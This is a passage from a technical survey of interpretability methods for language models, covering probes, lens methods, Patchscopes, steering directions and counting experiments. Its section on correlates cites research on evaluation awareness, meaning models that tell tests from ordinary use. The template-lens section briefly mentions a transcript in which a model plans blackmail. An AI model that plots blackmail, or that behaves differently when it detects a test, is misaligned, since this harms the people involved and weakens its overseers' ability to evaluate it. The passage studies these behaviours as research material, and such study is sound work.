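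Voita and Titov measured how many bits it takes to transmit the tags in Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's word vectors. The probe was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% accurate on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 302. A second code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, gave 163 and 267 kilobits. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

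Description length is a better guide than accuracy to whether a probe has memorized its labels. But it doesn't rule out that the probe is reading something correlated with the property instead of the property itself, because a misleading cue that is easy to read from an activation also gives a short description length.

### Correlates in the data

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, is an example. Several teams trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' messages and took high accuracy as evidence that models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice, which the probes may have detected instead.

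*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two by having another model rewrite users' messages in benchmark format. The standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary messages, matched for length. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

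| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a test dataset | 0% | 100% |
| Users' messages as written | 0% | 0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned to detect the format. A control task with random labels would not have revealed this, because randomizing the labels also removes their correlation with the format.

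It is less certain that the paired probe recovered a genuine signal about context, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) says it did. The probe may have learned to recognize the source of the prompts, because both sets of users' messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and none of the test prompts did. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test, although those prompts are meant for testing.

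In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how accurately a probe can detect a concept when it has learned only the concept's correlates. They trained linear probes on an image classifier for 148 concepts, such as "horse". For each concept, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe with these as its positive examples. The second probes never saw their concept in training, but they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the original probes and 50% by chance. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of what the original probes had learned was therefore probably the surroundings in which a concept tends to appear.

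The wording of prompts can also affect a probe's direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two directions for the same concept were far less aligned when built from different prompt framings than when built from separate halves of the examples with the same framing.

### When a probe fails

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, trained on these examples, did not find the property at this layer and position. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's one clear failure, on questions about causal judgement, their probe on Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. But if one activation leads the model to the correct answer and another from the same chain doesn't, the two must differ in a way that affects its answer. When the researchers used these activations to build a separate direction for each question and applied it to the direct prompt, accuracy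 rose from 56% to 86%. The difference may lie along a different direction for each question, in which case no single linear probe would find it.

A linear probe may miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly, as in the agreement example. Training a nonlinear probe as well is a way to check for this. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.560 on one difficult label and a nonlinear probe scored 0.525, so the restriction to linear probes did not explain the failure.

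*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) tested for nonlinearity without a probe. It grouped words with the same part of speech into clusters that don't overlap with those of other tags. With 17 tags, most models' words formed 17 clusters, one per tag, which means that linear boundaries suffice. RoBERTa-large's formed 1,487, but a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the training examples, so the nonlinearity affected very few words.

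A probe trained on too few examples can fit noise, as the birth-year probe without a penalty did. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the earlier theory to measure what a learner can extract from a limited dataset. With very few examples, using BERT's activations gave worse predictions than ignoring them. A researcher can check whether a probe has too little data by training it on increasing amounts. If the held-out loss is still falling at the largest amount, a probe that failed might succeed with more examples. Repeating the training also helps, since Zhou and Srikumar found that one classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8% between runs.

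A probe can fail because it reads the wrong position. In "The cats that chased the dog slept", a model that reads from left to right can't represent at *The* that the subject is plural, because it hasn't processed *cats* yet. A probe for number will fail there even if the model represents number clearly at *cats*. In *Cosine Misleads*, probes for the answer letter had a selectivity above 25 points at one position and below 10 at another.

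### Baselines for a probing claim

Each baseline below tests a different explanation for a probe's accuracy.

| Baseline | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | The labels are unbalanced |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | The score comes from chance or from choosing the best of many layers |
| A classifier that sees only the text | Surface features are enough |
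| The same probe on the input embeddings | Later layers add little that the probe can use |
| The same probe on a model with random weights | Training did not make the property readable |

The shuffled-label baseline has to go through the same selection as the real probe. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes with shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. A researcher who reports the real probe's best layer should compare it with 0.622. The real probes had AUROCs of 0.71–0.77, so they still exceeded this baseline. The paper concludes that they detect correctness rather than a spurious pattern, but shuffled labels can't establish that, for the same reason as in the evaluation-awareness example.

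A classifier that sees only the text is a better check for spurious patterns. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained one on short sequences of characters. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained one on word frequencies. That classifier did significantly worse than the probe, which suggests that the probe detected more than vocabulary. If the examples come from two different collections, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier one can build from the collections' surface differences.

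A probe can score well above chance even on a model with random weights. In the GPT-2 experiments by Li and colleagues, a linear probe for real parts of speech scored 38.8% on such a model, three times the accuracy of always choosing the most common tag. On the trained model it scored 89.6%. The contribution of training is closer to the 51-point difference between the two models than to the 77 points by which the probe on the trained model beat the most common tag.

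The researcher also needs to test the probe on data in which the suspected correlate no longer goes with the label, such as users' messages in benchmark format. If the probe still predicts the label well, the researcher can claim that this family of probes can decode the property at this layer and position, and can report how far its accuracy exceeds each baseline. Finding out whether the model uses the property requires experiments that change the activation.

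## The common mathematical form of lenses and probes

Lenses and linear probes do the same basic calculation, which is to take the dot product of an activation with a set of fixed directions. If d_k is the direction for item *k* (a vocabulary token, or a class such as "plural noun") and c_k is a constant, the score of *k* for the activation *h* is

s_k = d_k · h + c_k

Softmax or a logistic function then turns the scores into probabilities, while a regression probe uses the score directly as its prediction. The methods differ in where the directions come from. The logit lens takes them from the unembedding matrix, the tuned lens from a fit to the model's output, the Jacobian lens from an average derivative, and a linear probe from labelled data.

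### Four sources of directions

Normalization seems to break this pattern, because it divides by a number that depends on the activation. Gong and colleagues show why it matters little for the J-lens in models that normalize without subtracting the mean. Let u_w be the unembedding row for the token *w*, Γ the diagonal matrix of learned gains, and r(z) the root mean square of the numbers in a vector *z*. The J-lens logit of *w* is then

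(J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w) · h / r(J_ℓ h)

The divisor is the same for every token, so the dot products alone determine the ranking. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Replacing J_ℓ h with A_ℓ h + b_ℓ gives the tuned lens, whose bias term adds the constant u_w · Γ b_ℓ to the score of *w* before the division. (In models whose normalization also adds a learned offset, each token gets a further constant that the divisor doesn't scale, so the ranking can shift a little.)

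| Method | Directions | Training data | Target | Output | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Unembedding rows | None | None | A score for each token | The output layer would favour this token if it received the activation now |
| Tuned lens | Unembedding rows times a fitted matrix, plus a bias | Ordinary text | The model's final distribution | A score for each token | The activation predicts that the model will favour this token |
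| Jacobian lens | Unembedding rows times the average Jacobian | Ordinary text, used only to average derivatives | None | A score for each token | Activations like this one tend to push the model towards this token, now or later |
| Linear probe | Weights fitted to labels | Labelled examples | The label | A class or a quantity | A linear readout can decode the property |

### A worked example

In a simple example that ignores normalization, a model has three-number activations and a vocabulary of two tokens. The unembedding row is (1, 0, 0) for *yes* and (−1, 0, 0) for *no*. Coordinate 2 stores some property, such as whether a statement is true, as +2 or −2. The later layers add half of coordinate 2 to coordinate 1 and change nothing else.

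If the middle activation is (0, 2, 0), the final activation is (1, 2, 0). The logits are 1 for *yes* and −1 for *no*, so the model gives *yes* a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

The logit lens multiplies (0, 2, 0) by the unembedding rows directly. Both logits are 0, so it gives *yes* 50%. The J-lens first multiplies the activation by the Jacobian of the later layers, which is

J = [1, 0.5, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1]

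with semicolons separating the rows. The lens vector for *yes* becomes (1, 0.5, 0), its score is 1, and the J-lens gives 88%, as the model does. A probe with the direction (0, 1, 0) and a threshold of zero is always right about the property, but its output doesn't include the word the model will say.

A tuned lens trained on varied activations would learn the same vector as the J-lens. But suppose that coordinate 3 always equals coordinate 2 in the training data. The lens must reproduce an effect of 0.5 times coordinate 2, and it can give any part of that weight to coordinate 3 without changing its training predictions. A penalty on large weights favours an even split, because 0.25² + 0.25² is less than 0.5² + 0². Gradient descent from the identity matrix would also split the weight evenly, since both coordinates receive identical updates. With an even split, the lens vector for *yes* is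 (1, 0.25, 0.25).

| Activation | Full model | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 2), as in training | 88% | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| (0, 2, 0) | 88% | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| (0, 0, 2) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 73% |

In the last row, the tuned lens falsely reads *yes* from coordinate 3, which the later layers don't use. The J-lens is right in all three rows because backpropagation uses the model's own weights, and no weight connects coordinate 3 to *yes*. A regularized probe trained on the same data would make the same mistake as the tuned lens and classify the property as present in (0, 0, 2).

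This result is consistent with the theorem of Yan and colleagues that the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope when activations are Gaussian. The theorem requires an invertible covariance matrix, and two coordinates that are always equal make it singular, so there is no unique slope to compare with the Jacobian. If coordinate 3 differed from coordinate 2 by even a little independent noise, an unpenalized fit with unlimited data would recover the weights 0.5 and 0. In real models, concepts that nearly always occur together make the covariance matrix nearly singular, and a fit with limited data may well split the weight between them.

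The J-lens can also miss information the model uses, but for a different reason: it averages derivatives over prompts. Suppose the later layers add half of coordinate 2 to coordinate 1 in half of all prompts and subtract it in the other half, depending on how the question is phrased. The model then uses coordinate 2 every time, but the average derivative is zero and the J-lens stays at 50%. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) derives a more general result that the J-lens favours "coherent features", which are directions whose effects grow strongly through the layers and point the same way across contexts. Ostrow tested the theory on a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with hidden states. Making the process's features more or less coherent changed the J-lens's response as the theory predicted.

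### From scores back to activations

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, treat readouts as one half of a two-way translation. An encoder turns the activation *x* into interpretable scores *z*, and a decoder turns the scores back into an activation:

z = σ(x · D)

x̂ = z · D⁻¹

The columns of *D* are the directions. σ is a function such as the logistic, and σ is omitted for the lenses' raw scores. To test an explanation of a score, a researcher changes that score, decodes the result into a new activation and runs the rest of the model from there. If the score stands for references to Paris, raising it should make the model write more about Paris.

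For the logit lens, *D* contains the unembedding vectors. For the tuned lens, it contains the same vectors after the learned transformation. For a yes-or-no probe, it contains a single direction. The framework also covers sparse autoencoders, which learn tens of thousands of directions or more from unlabelled activations. People or other models then have to label these directions. The J-lens came after the framework but also fits it, with the lens vectors as the columns of *D*.

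Only the sparse autoencoder comes with a decoder. *D* usually has no exact inverse, so Bhalla and colleagues use a pseudoinverse to decode the two lenses' scores. In the worked example, the logit lens's scores for (0, 2, 0) are both zero, which decode to (0, 0, 0). The J-lens's scores are 1 and −1, which decode to (0.8, 0.4, 0), the shortest activation that would produce them. Neither result recovers the original activation, because many activations share the same scores. Bhalla and colleagues use a low-rank version of the pseudoinverse because the full one is numerically unstable, but this discards still more information. For probes, they skip decoding and add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation.

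The size of the new score also matters, because a fixed value can be huge in one context and negligible in another. For the lenses, Bhalla and colleagues therefore set the chosen token's score to a multiple of the highest existing score. Even then, the decoded activation may be unlike any the model normally produces.

As first published, the logit and tuned lenses were mainly decoding tools with little use for intervention, which is how Barez and colleagues describe them. After Bhalla and colleagues added decoders, edits through the lenses outperformed edits through probes on simple topics such as coffee or chess.

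*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses another method to get from J-lens readings back to activations. A model has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a weighted sum of lens vectors in infinitely many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for the best approximation that uses only a few vectors, typically no more than 25, all with nonnegative weights. This gives a less redundant list of concepts than ranking tokens by score, which puts many near-synonyms at the top. But the approximation never accounts for more than 10% of the variance of the activations, so even a good short list of words leaves out most of what an activation contains.

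### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) unifies many of the same methods without starting from directions. In a Patchscope, a researcher takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into a second run, on a different prompt designed to get the model to put the activation's content into words. For instance, the researcher can insert an activation at "X" in "Tell me facts about X" and read what the model writes next.

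Five settings define a Patchscope: the second prompt, the position and layer where the activation is inserted, the model that receives it, and a map applied to it beforehand. If the activation is inserted at the last layer, only the output layer is left to run, so the second prompt makes no difference. This is the logit lens if the map is the identity, and the tuned lens if the map is a learned affine one. The J-lens, which came two years later, also fits this form, with J_ℓ as the map.

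Linear probes don't fit the Patchscopes framework. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list the settings that reproduce each earlier method, and the entry for probing is "N/A". A probe's output comes from a classifier trained on labels rather than from a language model's output layer, so there is no second model run for the settings to describe. The encoder-decoder framework of Bhalla and colleagues groups probes with lenses because both use directions, whereas Patchscopes groups lenses with methods that run many more layers because they all use the language model itself to interpret activations.

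Prompting the model can extract much more information from an activation than a dot product can. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to recover a country's capital from the country's activation, their prompting method, a Patchscope, succeeded 62% of the time, averaged over layers. A logistic-regression probe never succeeded, probably because it can choose only among classes it was trained on, and nearly every country has its own capital. For the position an athlete plays, which has few classes, the probe scored 76% and the Patchscope 72%.

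Patchscopes can also return descriptions that nobody listed in advance. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, for example, read the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" layer by layer. The description was "Country in the United Kingdom" at the first two layers, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife at the fifth, and Diana herself at the sixth.

The extra power makes the results harder to interpret. If an activation represents only *France*, the remaining layers can supply *Paris* from the model's own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information, and they claim only that the activation and that computation together produce the answer. Powerful probes raise the same concern, and here most of a language model serves as the probe.

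### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens to read words of more than one token. It is a linear probe that imitates a lens, and it detects whether the model is about to output a given word.

To make the direction for a word *w*, they asked the AI model Claude for short passages that *w* would naturally continue, each ending just before *w*. They ran the model under study on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position. This average is μ_w. With μ and Σ as the mean and covariance over the passages for all of about 12,700 words, and λ as a small penalty, the template at each layer is

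t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

This is a linear discriminant, a standard direction for separating two groups. The difference μ_w − μ is the average shift in activations before *w*, and the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. In the earlier example of a probe for plural nouns, where the activation was (*s* + *n*, *n*) and *n* was noise, the difference of means points along (1, 0). Multiplying it by the inverse covariance gives a vector along (1, −1), which cancels the noise, as logistic regression does.

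Stein's lemma links this probe to the J-lens. The lemma is easiest to see for a single number *x* with a probability density *p*. For a function *g* that doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts gives

E[g′(x)] = −E[g(x) · (log p)′(x)]

so one can compute the average slope of *g* without differentiating *g*. If *p* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then (log p)′(x) is −(x − μ)/σ², and the right-hand side becomes E[g(x)(x − μ)]/σ². In many dimensions, the result is

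E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

Now let *x* be an activation and g(x) the probability that the next word is *w*. The left-hand side is how much small changes in the activation change the probability of *w*, on average, which is close to what the J-lens measures. Weighting activations by the probability of *w* gives the average activation before *w*, so the expectation on the right-hand side equals P(w)(μ_w − μ). If we leave out λ, the whole right-hand side is the template multiplied by P(w). A researcher could therefore estimate an average derivative by sorting and averaging activations, without backpropagation.

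The assumptions don't hold exactly. Gurnee and colleagues point out that activations are not Gaussian and that the next word depends on more than one activation, because later layers also attend to other positions. Their J-lens also differentiates the final activation, not the probability of a word. The J-lens uses ordinary text, while the template lens uses passages written for the purpose. The J-lens also includes effects on later positions, while the template lens covers only the next word.

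Yan and colleagues give an exact expression for the error from the first of these failures. The least-squares slope minus the average Jacobian equals

E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

where *f* is the map computed by the later layers, and *r* is the gap between the actual gradient of the log density and the one a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would have. The error vanishes if the activations are Gaussian, but also if *f* is linear, whatever the distribution. It should therefore shrink in late layers, where little computation remains, as Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B.

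In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, the template lens identified concepts that span several tokens, as they had designed it to do. On a transcript in which a model plans blackmail, the J-lens showed the fragments *black* and *ext*, while the template lens showed *blackmail*. On 126 multihop prompts, the J-lens found single-token intermediates only slightly more often than the template lens. As the intermediate grew from one token to four, the J-lens's success rate fell sharply, while the template lens's stayed roughly constant. *Template lens*, an open version for Qwen3.6-27B, reports reproducing this comparison on a pilot set of 12 words.

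The template lens also has the weaknesses of a fitted method. In early layers it sometimes gives the answer without showing the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does. If two coordinates were always equal, its penalty would split the weight between them, as in the worked example. At the last layer, the template lens's top ten words included the word the model was about to produce only 67% of the time. A few words also appeared near the top for many unrelated activations, and Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the vocabulary.

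Words can be scored by projecting activations onto their templates, but a word can then rank high just because its template vector is long. This problem put *fried* at the top of one of Tuomi's lists. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which provides templates for 13,174 words and phrases such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand", avoids it by using cosine similarity.

Researchers still have to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. For longer phrases, Gurnee and colleagues trained a second model, the "oracle lens", to generate phrases whose templates add up to the activation. On the blackmail transcript, it produced "personal leverage over him". Its phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, measured after rescaling the activations with the inverse covariance.

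### Directions that read and directions that write

A direction that works well for reading a concept is not always the right one to add when steering the model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove this for the last layer.

A reading direction for a concept can come from pairs of words that differ only in that concept. If the vector differences *queen* minus *king* and *woman* minus *man* are parallel in the unembedding matrix, their shared direction represents male versus female. If the next word is certain to be either *king* or *queen*, the log-odds of *queen* are proportional to the dot product of the activation with this direction, which is the form of a logistic-regression probe.

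However, a trained probe can differ from this direction. If the French texts in the training data are mostly about men, a probe for gender may learn to use signs of French. The direction from the word pairs can't pick up those signs, because *king* and *queen* are both English. Park and colleagues therefore call it something like an ideal probe.

Their writing direction comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The contexts in each pair must differ in the target concept but not in any concept that can vary independently of it. Adding this direction to an activation changes the probability of a female word relative to a male one without affecting, say, the choice between English and French.

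An example with two-number activations shows why the reading and writing directions differ. Suppose the reading direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises both the gender and French scores by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the French score unchanged, so (1, −1) is the writing direction for gender. It would be a poor reading direction for gender because it responds to changes in the second number, which are unrelated to gender.

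Park and colleagues show that reading and writing directions coincide if one replaces the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", under which independent concepts are at right angles. They estimate this inner product from the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Multiplying a reading direction by the inverse of this covariance matrix gives the corresponding writing direction.

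The template lens uses the same kind of operation in reverse. The difference of class means shows how activations change when the property changes, so it is closer to a writing direction. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance of the activations turns it into a reading direction. In the plural-noun example, switching from singular to plural moves the activation along (1, 0), but the best direction for reading grammatical number is (1, −1). A researcher who steers with the weights of a logistic-regression probe may therefore be adding the wrong vector.

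The experiments on LLaMA-2 support the theory less strongly than one might expect from the proofs. Many inner products meet the theory's conditions, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them, so they took the simplest. They also reported that independent concepts were represented by directions nearly at right angles. Lee and colleagues point to later work showing that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly at right angles too, and that rescaling by the inverse covariance can produce this result even when the concepts are not independent.

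In middle layers, adding a vector to an activation can change the model's output even when the logit lens cannot read the answer there. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are differences between average activations that make a model perform a task, such as giving opposites, without being shown examples. He expected the logit lens to fail wherever steering failed. Across 4,032 combinations of prompt formats on six models, he instead found that steering could work where the logit lens failed. Similarly, in the worked example, adding (0, 2, 0) to an activation of zeros raises the model's probability of *yes* from 50% to 88%, but the logit lens still gives 50%.

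### Probes shaped like a component

The data processing argument left researchers with no obvious rule for how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component whose access to information one wants to measure. The family of predictors that defines usable information is then the set of functions the component could compute with different weights.

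On this principle, a linear probe is right for the last layer, because the output layer is also a linear map followed by softmax. A new probe trained there measures what an output layer could extract, while the logit lens uses the model's own output weights and so shows what its output layer does extract.

For earlier layers, Pimentel and colleagues modeled their probe on the attention head, because attention is the only part of a transformer that combines several tokens. This attentional probe computes a weight for each pair of words, as a real head does, but uses new matrices trained to make the weights match the sentence's parse tree. The researchers estimated that an average English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 of these bits (90%) from BERT's seventh layer and did almost as well on two related models. It extracted far less from a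 BERT with random weights.

A more restricted probe, modelled on Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, recovered only 23 bits. It uses the same matrix for both words of a pair, whereas attention heads can use different ones, so a researcher relying on the probe would have underestimated what attention can access.

Pimentel and colleagues then replaced the trained attention weights with BERT's own. No single head's weights strongly resembled parse trees. Different heads might each track a few grammatical relations, or BERT might not use trees in this form at all. The principle makes a probe's result more relevant to the model, but the result still shows only what the model could use, which is an upper limit on what it does use.

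### Why linear readouts work

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the transformer architecture requires concepts to be readable by a dot product, despite the model's many nonlinear steps. The output layer reads the residual stream through a linear map, and so does the part of attention that copies information from one position to another. If a component reads a concept as the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector *w*, only the part of the activation along *w* can affect the result. The concept must therefore lie along the same direction in every context, whether the text contains "France" or "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

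The proof is correct but shows less than the paper's title suggests. It covers only "communicable" features, which by definition can be recovered by a linear map. The theorem therefore shows that linearly readable features lie along fixed directions, but not that the features a model uses must be linearly readable.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a format that other transformers often learn for this kind of arithmetic, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. The format of the activations evidently depends on the output layer that reads them, and a nonlinear output layer lets the model use formats that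 a linear probe can't read.

This supports linear probes at the last layer but weakens the case for them in the middle of a model. The main components that read activations there include feedforward networks, which are the same kind of component as the nonlinear output network in the experiment. Each of their neurons starts with a dot product, which may encourage linear formats, but many neurons together can read other formats too.

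Saurez and colleagues also derive a practical method from the theory. If the word "France" expresses the concept directly, its activation should point along the concept's direction, and a researcher could use it as a probe without labelled examples. They compared attention-head outputs in LLaMA3-8B for class names with those for indirect descriptions. An animal's name was closer to descriptions of that animal than to descriptions of others in 97.6% of heads, and for cartoon characters the figure was 86.0%. This is good evidence that many concepts have a direction that stays similar across wordings, though classes with a one-word name are the easiest case.

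The same model stores some relations linearly and not others, so architecture alone can't explain why linear representations form. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose two sides often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals. It found none for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

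## Why a probe can succeed where the logit lens fails

A linear probe can often read a property from an activation when the logit lens can't. This can happen for several reasons, though researchers tend to conclude that the model has the answer but can't express it. The information may lie along a direction that the output layer ignores or sit at a different token position, or a later layer may override it with a wrong answer. A nonlinear probe may be decoding a format that no dot product can read, and sometimes the probe has only learned a shortcut. Counting is a good test case because language models often miscount, while probes on their activations make few mistakes.

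### Counting animals with Qwen3-8B

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, short passages that mentioned cats and other animals, such as dogs, and asked how many cats each one mentioned. The answer was 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12, equally often. The model was bad at this. On a version with counts from 1 to 9, it chose the right digit 13.7% of the time when limited to those nine digits, compared with 11.1% for random guessing.

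At each layer, Garcia averaged the activations at all mentions of the animal and trained a ridge regression to predict the count from this average. The best probe reached an R² of 0.997. The logit lens, applied to the same averages and limited to the numbers from 1 to 20, was most accurate at layer 21, where it was right 23.4% of the time. Always giving the same answer would be right 16.7% of the time.

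R² and accuracy are not directly comparable, but the gap is real. The six counts have a variance of 14.5, so an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 0.2, and rounding the probe's predictions would nearly always give the right count.

Two features of the test make the gap look larger than it is. Qwen3 writes 12 as two tokens, so the lens can't show the whole answer for a sixth of the prompts. More importantly, the model never computes the averaged activation, and when it answers, its output layer reads the last token of the prompt rather than the animal mentions. At that last token, the lens peaked at 41.6% at layer 26, slightly above the final layer's 38.6%.

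A probe at the last token still did far better. On the version with counts from 1 to 9, a ridge probe at layer 2 was right 96.0% of the time after rounding. The difference in position therefore explains some but not most of the gap.

### Does the output layer ignore the count?

Garcia's explanation is that the probe's direction is nearly orthogonal to the unembedding rows for numbers, so moving an activation along it would hardly change the digits' logits. The average absolute cosine similarity between the direction and those rows was at most 0.032 at every layer and 0.016 overall, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions average about 0.012. By comparison, a probe trained to predict the model's own next token had a cosine similarity of 0.115 with the unembedding rows.

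However, a low cosine similarity doesn't reliably predict failure. On more varied, natural passages, Qwen3-8B gave the right number within its first 15 tokens 88.7% of the time, although the cosine similarity was still only 0.015. When Garcia trained the digit rows on counting examples, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5%, but the cosine similarity reached only 0.028, which would still count as nearly orthogonal.

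The reason is that the average cosine doesn't measure what the output layer needs. Suppose the count is *c* and the logit of each digit *k* is

k·c − k²/2

This value is largest for the digit closest to *c*, so the model would always answer correctly. The rows for larger digits need steeper slopes along the count direction, and activations have to move far enough along it for the differences to matter. An average of absolute cosines doesn't measure the slopes or how far the activations move.

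The similarity to the digit rows also depends on which direction is compared. The difference of class means tracks how activations change with the count better than a ridge probe's weights do. Its cosine similarity with the digit rows was 0.038, about three times the random value, which Garcia still considers near random.

A logistic-regression classifier trained on final-layer activations predicted the correct digit for every example in a held-out test, while the model's own output rows were right only 10% of the time. Both readouts are linear, and there is no later layer that could suppress the count. The model's digit rows must therefore fail to extract information that other rows could.

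The vectors for digits are also shorter than average (1.46 against 1.64), so digits tend to rank below spaces, line breaks and punctuation. Tripling the length of the digit vectors without changing their direction raised accuracy over the whole vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%, about what the model scored when only digits were allowed. A logit lens that ranks the whole vocabulary can therefore miss a digit just because its vector is short.

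### Two repairs

If the output rows are the problem, replacing them should help. Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 numbers. In a second repair, Garcia left the output layer unchanged and adapted the attention layers with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights. This repair used 7.67 million trainable numbers.

| Model | Choice among nine digits | Free generation |
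|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 0% |
| Attention adapted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The 83.1% is an average over five runs on a mixture of counting animals, counting characters and addition. Those runs ranged from 71.5% to 89.0%. On counting animals alone, three runs scored between 94.5% and 97.0%.

The retrained rows fail in free generation because the model doesn't begin its answer with a digit. In a separate test with the same kind of repair, none of the model's answers contained a digit in the first eight tokens. When Garcia blocked every token except digits, the repaired model answered correctly 59.2% of the time.

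The first repair is weaker evidence about the original fault than it seems, because nine output rows trained on labelled counts are a nine-class linear probe on the final activation. Their success confirms that a linear readout can decode the count there, which the logistic regression had already shown. Their score is also only 60.7%. Garcia attributes the shortfall to competition from the rest of the vocabulary, but the test allowed only the nine digits. The training procedure is a more likely cause, at least in part, since a different optimizer raised the score to 67.5%.

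The second repair shows that the model can learn to deliver the count to the output. It raised the logit lens's accuracy at the last layer from 9.3% to 71.8%, while the early probe direction remained as far from the digit rows as before. That fits a failure in the later layers, which should convert the count into a digit. But the repair doesn't show where the original model went wrong, because changing a component can help even if that component wasn't at fault. In a single-run comparison of places to apply LoRA, adapting only the feedforward networks raised accuracy in free generation to 96.0%, and adapting attention raised it to 63.5%.

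### What the probe reads at layer 0

The probe on the averaged activations already has an R² of 0.977 at layer 0. Either Qwen3-8B counts almost immediately, or the probe reads something simpler that is correlated with the count.

An R² of 0.977 still leaves a typical error of about 0.6, compared with 0.2 at layer 3. On the easy prompts, with counts of 1 to 3, the R² at layer 0 is only 0.664, mostly because these counts vary less. The typical error is still about 0.5, which is too large to tell one cat from two reliably. The probe at layer 0 reads a rough magnitude, and the precise count appears over the next few layers. This is consistent with a test in which Garcia fed the probe's estimate directly into the digits' logits. Accuracy was 65.6% with the probe from layer 0 and 100% with probes from layer 2 onwards.

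The probe can't be inferring the count from the length of the passage, because the benchmark combines every count with every length. The averaging is a more plausible source. Suppose the activation at each mention of a cat encodes a running count, from 1 at the first mention to *n* at the last. The average of these counts is (n + 1)/2, from which a linear probe can recover *n* exactly, although the researcher had to supply the positions of the mentions. Even one round of attention could produce a rough version of this count at each mention, for instance by measuring what share of the preceding words are *cat*.

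Garcia's control with shuffled labels gave an R² of −0.042, which rules out overfitting but not such cues. The probe directions for synthetic and natural passages had a cosine similarity of only 0.114. Garcia infers that the model stores counts in separate subspaces for each format, but probes that rely on different cues in each format would also have a low similarity. Training the same probe on a model with random weights would show how much of the early score comes from the architecture and the averaging.

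Probes in other counting experiments can more easily rely on shortcuts. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models how often a word occurs in a list containing only that word. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe at the last token had an R² of −0.17 at the embedding and above 0.99 one layer later. But the count equals the length of the list, so the probe could succeed by reading the last token's position. The experiment also used only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15.

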